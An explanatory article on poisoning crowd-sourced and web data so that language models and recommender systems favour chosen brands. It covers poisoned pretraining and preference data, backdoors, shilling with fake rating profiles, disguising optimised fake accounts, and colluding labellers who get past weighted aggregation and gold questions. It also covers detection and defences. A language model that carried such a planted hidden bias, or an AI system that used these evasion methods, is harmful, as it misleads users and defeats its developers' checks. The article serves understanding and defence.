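# Poisoned crowd-sourced and web data that favours particular companies, products or groups

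## How crowds and web pages shape a model, and what it means to favour an entity

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the system trained on it behaves as the contributor wants. Machine-learning systems are vulnerable to it because they learn their behaviour from examples, which often come from strangers. According to a taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, the earliest known attack dates from 2006. It targeted a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Most early attackers wanted to break the system, but a contributor can also use poisoning more like advertising, to make a system prefer a chosen company, product, person or group (the *target entity*) while otherwise behaving normally.

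### From contributor to answer

Crowds shape a model most directly in a recommender system, the software a shop or film site uses to choose what to show each customer. The system learns from customers' product ratings what each person is likely to want. Anyone who can open an account can contribute ratings. The platform has to check them, including for *sybil accounts*, which are multiple accounts controlled by one actor pretending to be many people.

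Models also learn from a different crowd, workers paid to label data. A company that needs ten thousand photographs sorted by content pays workers on an online platform a small sum for each photograph, then trains a model on their answers. It can check the answers by giving the same photograph to several workers and comparing their labels.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in data from outsiders at several stages. In *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of such text, which would take one person roughly 50,000 years to read without stopping. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's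 own crawler collected.

Anyone who can publish a web page or post on someone else's can contribute to this stage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Site owners decide who may post, the crawler's operators decide what to copy, and the model's developers decide what to filter out, so nobody controls the whole process. OpenAI lists filters for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information and illegal content, none of which covers a well-written paragraph praising a printer.

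*Fine-tuning* then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. OpenAI reports that vendors and hired professionals create some of its training data, and that its earlier models generate more. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers often check fine-tuning data by hand. They cannot do this for pre-training data because there is too much of it.

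Developers also collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers with a record of which one people judged better. They can use this data to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers to guide the assistant's training. Some of the judges are paid. In the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging crowd workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Other judges are users. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the company may train on chats that people rate with the thumbs buttons or otherwise agree to share.

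A contributor needs only an account to use that last route, and the developer alone is responsible for checking. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user could change what a feedback-trained model told everyone else, using only prompts and up or down votes. People also vote on public ranking sites, where they compare answers from two models. Those votes determine which model ranks highest, and the site's operator has to police them.

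The last way for outside content to influence a chatbot's answers comes after training. In *retrieval*, the chatbot's software fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question, and the model composes its answer from them. Anyone whose page the search finds has contributed. The search provider and the chatbot's operator check the pages, for instance by ranking some kinds of site above others. Strictly speaking, such a page is not data poisoning, because no training takes place, and its influence can end when the page disappears. Journalists often treat the two as the same thing. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily), the engineer Lian Yunbo insists on the distinction and compares retrieval to handing the model a reference room that someone has doctored.

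### What a poisoner may want

Some poisoners try to degrade a model's overall performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example, researchers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began discarding real messages. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because standard accuracy figures fall.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters, which makes it harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues planted one that made models produce gibberish in up to 100% of answers when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' text was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models on the same measure. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against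 Large Language Models*, call this property clean performance. The compromised model should closely match the original on ordinary inputs to avoid suspicion. However, an investigator might find the specific trigger, and users who never type it won't encounter the behaviour.

For companies and products, the most important aim is a standing preference, which needs no trigger and reaches every user who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation and give the example of a chatbot that always recommends HP printers over Epson ones. The older vocabulary, developed for image classifiers and visible triggers, does not fit it well. NIST's closest category is probably targeted poisoning, in which the attacker changes a model's output on a small set of inputs. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a software-security foundation's list of risks, names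 "biases" alongside backdoors.

A standing preference is hard to notice because no single answer may be bad. Someone asks which printer to buy for a home office, and the chatbot names a brand that many sensible people would also name. That recommendation can't be proved wrong with a reference book, as a poisoned claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile could be. The preference shows only across thousands of conversations, and each user sees just one. The usual quality tests would miss it too, because a model can favour one printer maker and still solve equations and write code as well as before. Filtering the data beforehand doesn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of text to get past most filters, because it is normal English without the debris that filters remove.

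An accident at OpenAI suggests how a bias can get past a company's checks. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra training signal, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good and early users seemed to like the model, though a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began a full rollback within days. There was no attack, and the company blames a combination of changes, so the episode isn't evidence about poisoning itself. But users quickly complained about the flattery, which appeared in all sorts of conversations, whereas a bias towards one printer brand would affect far fewer conversations and would probably annoy no one.

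### Measuring favour

Since no single answer gives the preference away, the measure has to be a count. Take two invented printer makers, Ostrel and Venning. A tester writes a question about which brand jams less, and an answer: "Ostrel printers jam less often than Venning printers." She then swaps the two names and leaves every other word alone. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so she can look up which version is more probable and give that brand a win. When researchers write that a model "prefers" Ostrel, this is often all they mean. For one comparison, Ostrel wins if

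p("Ostrel printers jam less often than Venning printers") > p("Venning printers jam less often than Ostrel printers").

She repeats this with many questions about ink, price, noise and so on. Ostrel's score is its wins divided by the number of comparisons. The model must not have trained on the test questions, or she may be measuring memory. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies, used 40 for the poison, and tested with the other 20.

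Many commercial chatbots don't show their probabilities, but a tester can ask them for a recommendation many times and count how often each name appears. She should also vary the order in which she lists the brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had three commercial models rank products and found that a product's position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in rank, while its brand name explained 1.2%.

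A model with no lean should score 50%, but most real models don't. The unpoisoned models that Graf and colleagues trained scored between 51% and 57% for the companies the poison would have favoured, averaged over three pairs of companies. Some of this lean presumably comes from one name being more common than the other, and some from what people on the web already think. A poisoned model should therefore be compared with a *clean baseline*, the same system trained without the poisoned data.

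Suppose Ostrel wins 108 times out of 200 (54%) with the clean model and 142 times (71%) with the model trained on poisoned data. The poison has added 17 percentage points. A tester who compared 71% with an even split would have reported 21, wrongly attributing to the poison four points that were already present in the clean model. If Ostrel had already won 70% of the time with the clean model, a result of 71% would be almost no evidence that the poison had an effect.

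Chance matters too. With 200 independent comparisons per model, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a gap of 17 is hard to put down to luck. With 20 comparisons it is about 15 points, and the same gap would prove very little. (Questions about printers resemble one another, so in practice the uncertainty is somewhat larger than this arithmetic suggests.)

An effect of a given size is more worrying if it took less poisoned data to produce, so researchers report it with the *poison rate*, the share of the training data that is poisoned. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker supplies a billion of every trillion training tokens. The rate depends on whether an author counts documents or tokens. If one document in a thousand is poisoned, and it is ten times as long as each of the others, the poison rate is 0.1% by documents and about 1% by tokens.

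### Planted favour and the ordinary kind

A gap over the clean baseline shows that the extra data changed the model, but not that anyone intended it to. *Planted favour* is a preference for a target entity that someone deliberately put into the data without disclosing it. Models also favour things without anyone having planted the preference.

One possible explanation is merit: Ostrel printers may really jam less, and the model may have picked that up from honest reviews. A tester can partly isolate this by giving the model two specification sheets and swapping the names on them. If the model keeps recommending the better sheet, it is responding to the described quality, but if its recommendation follows the name, something other than that quality is influencing it.

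A model may favour an entity just because it is popular in the data. When Chu and Hou gave models ten skincare products with identical specifications, the one real brand won all 670 trials, but an unknown rival could win half the time with a customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher. Nobody is known to have planted this preference for the real brand.

A developer can also promote companies openly, through advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Chu and Hou note that OpenAI labels the advertisements, places them below the answer and states that the answer is generated independently of them. Users can discount a labelled advertisement. If a developer trained its model to recommend a business partner without disclosing it, that would count as planting favour, just as it would if anyone else did it.

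A brand can get the same score from forged support as from real popularity, so counting its wins will not show whether the support is real. To find out, an investigator needs *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from, who supplied it and when.

Some cases are hard to classify even with a full record. Suppose the moderator of an Ostrel owners' forum asks all 5,000 members to post honest reviews so that chatbots will mention the brand more. Each review is sincere and comes from a different real person. If the appeal is public and the members write as owners, nothing is hidden, and the result is ordinary favour. The reviews may still be poor data, because people who answer a fan forum's appeal are hardly a fair sample of printer buyers, and a developer who knew about the campaign could reasonably give their reviews less weight. If the moderator organises the campaign in private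 and tells members to pose as passing customers, the hidden coordination makes it planted favour, even though the opinions are just as sincere. This classification is a little harsh on people who only wrote what they think, and one could draw the line elsewhere.

Now suppose Ostrel itself publishes 400 accurate pages of test reports, manuals and comparisons, partly so that chatbots will recommend it. Producing web content for this purpose is called *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), and practitioners in China call it "white-hat" when it avoids false or junk content and doesn't exploit technical loopholes. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal communications, told 北京青年报 that the only test of poison is whether the information is untrue. Ostrel's pages pass that test, and they also pass the test of disclosure as long as they appear under Ostrel's name. According to Zhang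 Dezhi of the China Advertising Association, the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek counts brands' registered official websites among its most trusted sources.

The two tests give different results if Ostrel pays forty news sites and bloggers to run the same accurate material as their own. Every statement about the printers is still true, but readers and developers see forty seemingly independent voices when one company has paid for them all, which is planted favour by the definition above. Fu Zhong counts endorsements under a false identity as untrue information, so he might well object to some of the material too. Lian Yunbo argues that such a campaign is hard to catch because any one article can pass for ordinary promotional copy, and only the whole batch shows its purpose. Even if an article is labelled "sponsored", the label may not reach the training data, since the software that Graf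 and colleagues used to turn web pages into training text removes whatever it does not treat as main content.

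## Fake ratings that promote a product in recommender systems

Fake product ratings are the oldest well-studied way to make crowd-sourced data favour a product. Researchers call the practice *shilling*, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. The attacker opens a group of fake accounts, known as sybils, and gives each one a plausible set of ratings plus a top rating for the target product.

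### How invented customers lift a product

The classic recommender works by *collaborative filtering*, which means predicting what a customer will like from the ratings of other customers with similar taste. In the user-based version, the system correlates two customers' ratings of the products both have rated. A similarity of 1 means that their ratings rise and fall together, and −1 means that they have opposite tastes. To predict Ana's rating of a product, the system asks how far above or below their own averages her most similar customers ("neighbours") rated it:

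prediction = Ana's average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / Σ similarity

Suppose an office-supplies shop wants to know whether to show Ana the Ostrel printer.

| Customer | Lamp | Stapler | Headset | Webcam | Ostrel printer | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
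| Dan | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.90 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |

Before the fake customers are added, the shop ignores Dan's ratings because his tastes are opposite to Ana's. Ben and Carla each rated the printer 0.8 below their own average of 2.8. Ana's average is 3, so the shop predicts she would rate it 2.2 and shows her something else.

The fake customers rate the other four products close to the average that real customers gave them. This makes them more similar to Ana than any real customer is. Both rate the printer 1.6 above their own average of 3.4, and the prediction becomes

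3 + (0.8 × −0.8 + 0.9 × −0.8 + 2 × 0.95 × 1.6) / (0.8 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.95) = 3.47.

If the shop used only the two most similar customers, both would be fake and the prediction would be 4.6. The attacker hasn't changed Ana's account or any genuine rating.

The fakes in the table are *average* profiles. To build them, an attacker must know each product's average rating, which many sites show beside the product. A *random* profile requires only the typical rating across the whole site, but it resembles real customers less. For example, a random profile of 3, 4, 2 and 3 would correlate negatively with Ana's ratings, so the shop would ignore it. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) describes a third type, the *bandwagon* profile, which gives top ratings to a few best-sellers and random ratings to other products. An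 attacker can build it from a public best-seller list, and because so many people have rated the best-sellers, it shares some rated products with almost every customer. Against user-based systems, it did about as well as the average profile.

### The early experiments

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured the effect of such profiles on recommendations. They took about a million ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group, and chose 22 films to promote. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. With 100 average profiles, the predicted ratings of the 22 films rose by 1.3 points on a five-point scale, and the number of these films in a typical user's top 40 recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. Even 25 random profiles raised that number to about 4.6.

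The hundred fake users were only 1.3% of all users, but each rated all 3,404 films in the catalogue, so they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. As Lam and Riedl acknowledge, an operator who looked for accounts with an unusually large number of ratings would have caught them. The usual quality measure, average prediction error, was much less help. It rose by at most 0.023 points because the attack distorted the predictions for 22 films and barely changed the rest.

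In the user-based system, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into people's top 40. This is a problem for shops because a new product has few ratings and its maker has the most to gain from promoting it. Lam and Riedl suggest giving new items initial ratings from trusted sources such as professional critics. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced people were shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard and found no evidence of it.

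They also tested an item-based system, which compares products instead of customers. It predicts Ana's rating of the printer from her ratings of other products that customers rate similarly. An attacker can change which products look alike, but not Ana's own ratings. The strongest promotion attack raised the average number of top-40 places held by the target films from 0.24 to about 0.8, more than tripling it but adding less than one place.

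A year later Mobasher and colleagues found a way around this with *segmented* profiles. These give top ratings to the target and to a few products that one group of customers loves, and the lowest rating to everything else, so the system associates the target with those favourites. They tested this on viewers who had given high ratings to at least three of five horror and suspense films, including *Alien* and *Jaws*. The promoted film reached these viewers far more often than it did with average profiles, even when only 1% of accounts were fake. This may be better for a seller than reaching everyone. For example, someone selling a children's fantasy book may mainly want to reach Harry Potter fans.

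Many later systems used *matrix factorisation*, which describes every customer and every product with a short list of numbers. The system predicts a rating by multiplying the customer's list by the product's list, entry by entry, and adding the results. Training adjusts the numbers to bring these predictions as close as possible to the ratings people gave. Although there is no list of neighbours for fake accounts to join, fake ratings still shift the product's numbers, which changes its predicted ratings for everyone.

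Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used an algorithm to design fake ratings. It started with random ratings, trained the recommender on them along with the real ones, and calculated how a small change in each fake rating would alter the target item's predicted ratings. It then adjusted all the fake ratings and repeated these steps. In a test on a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings by 138,000 users, the optimised ratings changed the target item's predicted ratings more than random ones did. The attacker in this experiment knows the recommender's algorithm and settings exactly, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary seller could do.

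The optimised accounts picked films to rate at random, while real people favour popular ones, so a standard statistical test could tell them apart from real users (p < 0.05). Li, Wang and colleagues therefore made a second version that drew sets of fake ratings with probability proportional to exp(βR − D). R is the attacker's gain, D measures how far the fake ratings differ from what real users gave each film, and β sets how much the attacker cares about gain over disguise. With β at 0.6, the same test gave p-values of about 0.7, so it found no evidence of a difference, and the attack was only slightly weaker.

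### Language models as recommenders and as reviewers

Controlling 1% of accounts is easy in a research dataset but hard on a site with ten million customers, where it means 100,000 accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes an attack that uses only 0.05% to 0.1% of accounts. The attack finds a "trigger" item that is easier to promote than the target, promotes it, and ties the target to it. The target became more visible in all three recommenders tested.

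Some recommenders now work much like language models, treating a customer's history as a sentence and generating the next item as a chatbot generates the next word. *AlignPoison* (2026) considers an attacker who can't see the model or any real customer's history, and can only add invented histories. The attacker wants the system to recommend a target item to anyone who has just chosen a popular one, such as a shop's most-bought product. This resembles a backdoor, except that ordinary customers set off the trigger by choosing the popular item.

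Other recommenders use a language model that reads product titles, so a seller can also promote a product by rewording its title. The attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) combines fake histories with a reworded title that makes the model more likely to recommend the product, and limits how far the title's meaning may change. A site can delete the fake histories, but sellers write their own titles, and it is hard for the site to object to an accurate one.

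Language models can also generate the fake customer profiles. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) uses language-model agents that simulate shoppers with individual tastes and need very little information about the system. Their profiles substantially raised the target product's rank.

Language models can also write convincing reviews to accompany fake ratings. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, half written by Amazon customers and half by OpenAI's o1 model. People correctly identified whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Language models did no better, and some did worse. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones, while the models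 tended to classify all reviews as real. The researchers had instructed o1 to imitate the length, tone and mistakes of real reviews, so fakes made with less care might be easier to detect.

Measuring how often companies do this is harder, because nobody can reliably label the fakes. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) approaches the problem indirectly, using 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, to compare the week before and the week after OpenAI released a cheaper or better model or cut its prices. Verified reviews, which are tied to a confirmed purchase or experience, barely changed. Relative to them, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points.

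Lerman and colleagues think companies were using the new models more to attack competitors than to praise themselves. That is plausible, but Trustpilot had already removed the fake reviews it caught, and it may be better at catching self-praise. The models might also have made it easier for dissatisfied customers to write complaints. The researchers expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another more, but found no significant change in similarity. I think the study is decent evidence that new models changed what people posted, and weaker evidence about who posted it.

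### Finding accounts that agree too closely

If the wording of a review reveals little, an operator can still look at how accounts behave together. *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, by Su, Zeng and Chen, was early to treat coordinated groups as a separate problem. A simple detector computes the similarity between every pair of accounts and looks for tight clusters. The two fake customers in the table have a similarity of exactly 1. Two real people might match on four products, but it would be odd for forty accounts to match on a hundred, and odder still if all forty gave five stars in the same week to a printer that everyone else dislikes. The operator can then delete the accounts or give their ratings less weight, as buyers of paid labels do with unreliable workers.

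A careful attacker adds noise, so that no two profiles match, and spreads the ratings over months. The accounts still have to resemble real customers to influence their recommendations, and the better they do this, the less they look like copies of one another. The disguise weakens the attack, as the second attack of Li, Wang and colleagues showed, but apparently only slightly.

Small attacks are also hard to find because real customers far outnumber fake accounts, so even a detector with a low error rate flags many real customers. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 500 of them fake, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real customers. It will flag 450 fakes and almost 10,000 real customers. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts are fake, so deleting them all would mostly remove real customers.

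A second check can reduce false alarms. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first screens accounts for behavioural signs that take little computation to check, then uses a language model to judge from titles and descriptions whether the items each suspect account rated make sense together. It worked against six kinds of attack and also against kinds absent from its training data. An account run by an agent with consistent, invented tastes would presumably be harder to catch this way. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. This makes each fake account more expensive, though a seller can still refund real buyers in exchange for five-star ratings.

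### Fans who reorder their playlists

Ratings that agree closely aren't always fake, since real fans can have the same tastes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could help a little-known musician by adding one song to their existing playlists. They simulated this with a million Spotify playlists and a public version of the recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow others and suggests only the few most likely to come next.

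The results depended heavily on where the fans placed the song. When a small group put it in the same place in every playlist, or at random, the system almost never recommended it. Placing it after the rarest song in each playlist worked much better, because the system has so little other evidence about what follows a rare song that one example can be enough. The researchers measured *amplification*, the share of other people's playlists for which the system recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans control. When fans controlled 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250, amplification reached 25, which means the system recommended the song for about 0.6% of other people's playlists. The quality of recommendations hardly fell, and no artist lost out disproportionately.

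Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast their strategy with shilling because it must satisfy an "authenticity constraint", which allows at most one edit to each playlist. The constraint limits how much a playlist changes, but it doesn't establish that the participants are sincere. A record label that paid 250 listeners to make the same edit would satisfy it, and so would one person with 250 copied playlists. The researchers warn that individuals who control many playlists, or artists who are already famous, could use the method.

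A campaign can't be judged by its results alone, because it can benefit users while misleading them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) sets out conditions under which coordinated users improve recommendations for a minority without harming the majority, and finds that the platform can benefit as well. But someone with 250 fake accounts might promote a wonderful unknown singer and please everyone who heard her, and the listeners would still be wrong about how many people had chosen her. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) points out that several groups with different aims may act on the same system, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed a single group.

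As with the Ostrel owners' forum, it matters more whether real people are acting openly. By that test, a public appeal to fans produces ordinary favour, while the paid listeners and copied playlists are planted. The fans' case isn't entirely clear-cut, because they chose the song's position to influence the software rather than because it sounds good there.

### The American rule on fake reviews

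American law also depends largely on whether reviewers are who they seem to be. A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, took effect in October 2024 and bans six practices, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), a guide from the public-relations trade site Everything-PR. Companies may not create, buy or sell fake reviews, including machine-written reviews attributed to people who don't exist. They may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, hide the fact that a reviewer works for them, or pass off a review site they control as independent. The rule also bans certain ways of suppressing bad reviews, and buying or selling fake followers and likes. Star ratings count as reviews even without any text. If a court treated each fake rating as a separate violation, 100 of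 them could cost a seller up to $5.3 million.

The FTC has acted against companies accused of much more than fake praise. In October 2026 a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation after the FTC accused it of defrauding people who sought help against sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The allegations included deceptive reviews. The case gives little indication of what would happen to a printer maker that had only invented a hundred customers. The rule may also fit newer recommenders poorly, since many of them learn from what people click, play and buy, and an invented purchase history isn't obviously a review.

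## Dishonest workers in paid data labelling

A company that pays for labels has more control over its crowd than a review site does. It can choose the workers, decide who sees which item and refuse to pay for bad work. But it hires them because it doesn't know the right answers, so it mostly has to judge each worker against the others. The workforce may also be very large. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

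### Combining several workers' answers

Giving each item to several workers reduces errors because one person's mistakes tend to differ from another's. Suppose workers sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and each is right 80% of the time. If five of them label a review independently, the majority answer will be right 94% of the time. But suppose two of the five have agreed to call every review of an Ostrel printer positive. A negative review will then get the wrong label if any of the three honest workers makes a mistake, which happens 49% of the time.

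A majority vote also counts careless workers as heavily as careful ones. The classic alternative, the Dawid-Skene model, dates from the late 1970s, and many researchers still use it as a baseline, according to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018). It describes each worker by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely that worker is to give each label for each true label. For example, a worker might label 95% of positive reviews correctly but call 30% of negative ones positive.

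The buyer knows neither the true labels nor the tables at the start, so the algorithm estimates each from the other. It can take the majority answers as a first guess at the truth and work out how often each worker departs from them. It then uses those tables to make a better guess at the truth, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. For any one item, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

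The probability that an item's true label is k, given the labels workers gave it, is proportional to the share of all items whose true label is k, multiplied by each worker's probability of giving the label they gave if the true label were k.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the model amounts to a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a worker who is right 90% of the time on both has a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A worker who is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.4, so one 90% worker outvotes five 60% workers.

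Weighting workers by their measured accuracy works well if they answer independently and their mistakes depend only on the true label. *SURF* (2020) states both assumptions, and colluders violate both. Suppose a worker labels 500 negative reviews, ten of them about Ostrel. She deliberately mislabels those ten and gets 90% of the rest right. Her measured accuracy on negative reviews is still 88%, so her labels keep nearly all their weight.

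When the answers are numbers, buyers can use *truth discovery*, a family of methods that Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe as combining conflicting information while estimating how reliable each source is. One widely used member is CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". It starts with equal weights and alternates between two steps. The first computes a weighted average for each item:

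combined score = Σ (worker's weight × worker's score) / Σ worker's weight

The second updates each worker's weight:

worker's weight = log (total squared error of all workers / this worker's own squared error)

"Error" here means distance from the combined score, since nobody knows the true score. A worker whose scores are close to the combined scores gets more weight, which pulls the combined scores towards that worker's scores.

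### Three colluders and one printer

Suppose ten workers score 20 products from 0 to 100 for build quality. An honest score is typically about 5 points off, so its squared error is about 25. Three of the workers have agreed to promote the Ostrel printer. They score the other 19 products honestly and add 40 points to the printer's score.

A plain average raises the printer's score by 3 × 40 / 10 = 12 points. CRH starts from this average and then updates the weights. Every worker has a squared error of about 500 from ordinary mistakes (20 × 25). On the printer, each honest worker is 12 points below the combined score, which adds 144 to their squared error, and each colluder is 28 points above it, which adds 784.

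| Round | Honest worker's squared error | Colluder's squared error | Honest worker's weight | Colluder's weight | Points added to the printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | equal | equal | 12.0 |
| 1 | 644 | 1,284 | 2.56 | 1.87 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 591 | 1,428 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 579 | 1,467 | 2.68 | 1.75 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 577 | 1,477 | 2.69 | 1.75 | 8.7 |

After that, the numbers barely change. CRH has removed little more than a quarter of the gain the colluders planted, because each colluder still has about 65% of an honest worker's weight.

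The colluders kept this much influence over the printer's score because they scored the other 19 products honestly. If they had added 40 points to all 20 products, their weights would have fallen sharply and each product would have gained only about 3.9 points. If everyone had scored 100 products and the colluders had lied only about the printer, it would have gained 11.1 points, almost as much as with a plain average.

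Adding 40 points is also rather easy to detect when honest workers are typically off by 5. If the colluders add only 10, a plain average raises the printer's score by 3 points and CRH raises it by 2.9, because the false scores are too close to ordinary error for CRH to change the workers' weights much.

The median does much better against the large lie. With ten scores, it is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth. Since the three colluders take the top places, both of these scores come from honest, if slightly generous, workers, and the printer gains about 2.8 points. Against the 10-point lie, the median is little better than CRH, with a gain of roughly 2.4. It also fails once colluders make up half of the workers on an item, and it gives good and bad workers equal weight, which CRH's weights were meant to avoid.

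### An attack designed by algorithm

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who adds workers and calculates what scores they should give. They modelled this as a two-level optimisation problem. At the inner level, the buyer runs CRH on all the scores to get combined scores and weights. At the outer level, the attacker, who knows how the buyer will process the scores, looks for the fake scores that move the combined scores of certain target items as far as possible.

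Solving both levels exactly would take too long, so their algorithm adjusts the fake scores step by step, much as Li, Wang and colleagues had done with fake film ratings, and reruns CRH after each change. It keeps every fake score between the lowest and highest honest scores for that item, so that a check for outliers won't catch it.

The researchers tested the attack on simulated scores, weather forecasts and a dataset called Emotion, in which 38 workers had scored 700 texts from −100 to 100 for how strongly each expressed an emotion such as surprise. Ten workers had scored each text. The attack targeted 60 of the texts. When 10% of workers were malicious, the average estimation error reached 93.69. By the paper's formulas, 10% means four fake workers in total, with one scoring each targeted text.

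That figure of 94 is the average squared difference between the combined scores before and after the attack. Its square root is about 9.7, so a typical target moved by roughly 10 points on a 200-point scale, which is a large shift for one dishonest worker among eleven to cause.

The optimised scores did more damage than random ones, and more than always giving the highest score that any honest worker had given. Fang and colleagues explain that the algorithm stopped attacking texts whose scores it had little chance of changing. The fake workers scored those texts much as the majority did, which raised their weights on the other texts. When 20% of workers were fake, they had higher weights than the honest ones.

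The attacker in these tests knew the aggregation method and every honest score. When the attacker knew only some of the honest scores, the attack did less damage but still beat the simpler attacks in most cases. The attack was also designed to maximise squared error, which counts rises and falls in a score equally. Someone promoting a brand needs its scores to rise, so the 9.7 points don't directly measure how much that person could raise them.

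Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, Median-of-Weighted-Average, sorts the workers on each item by score, divides them into groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. If the ten printer scores were divided into five pairs, the middle pair would contain two honest workers, so the printer would gain about 2.8 points, the same as with an ordinary median.

The second defence, Maximize Influence of Estimation, calculates how much the combined scores would change without each worker, and removes the workers who make the most difference. It would probably find the three colluders in the printer example. But the more honest work they did, the harder it would be to distinguish their influence from ordinary disagreement.

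Both defences substantially reduced the error. The second did better, but it had the unfair advantage of requiring the buyer to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. A buyer who guessed wrong would remove honest workers, possibly including an expert who disagreed with everyone else for good reason. Neither defence worked well against large attacks. On the weather data, with 30% of workers malicious, the first still left a mean squared error of 14.57, or a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees.

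### Checking the workers

Better arithmetic is of limited help if the labels are the buyer's only information. Buyers commonly mix in questions they already know the answers to, called *known-answer*, *gold* or *golden questions*, and see who gets them wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of such questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who gives 400 labels would get 20 of them.

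This is a good way to catch people who click at random, but it is much weaker against someone who lies about one brand. If one task in a hundred concerns Ostrel, there is only an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 questions does, and the colluder will answer all the others correctly. If buyers reuse a small set of questions, workers recognise the repeats and can warn one another.

Known answers are even harder to find for preference data, where workers choose the better of two chatbot replies. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking workers with pairs where the right preference is highly certain. These pairs are a fair test of effort, but a worker who wanted to favour Ostrel could answer the obvious questions correctly and skew only the close ones, where no one could show that the choice was wrong.

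Paying workers to agree with each other isn't a safe way to get honest labels. *AVeCQ* (2023), a design for anonymous crowdsourcing, considers a system that rewards workers for being close to the average answer. This gives them a reason to guess what others will say instead of reporting what they think. Flat pay removes that incentive, but it also removes the reward for accuracy.

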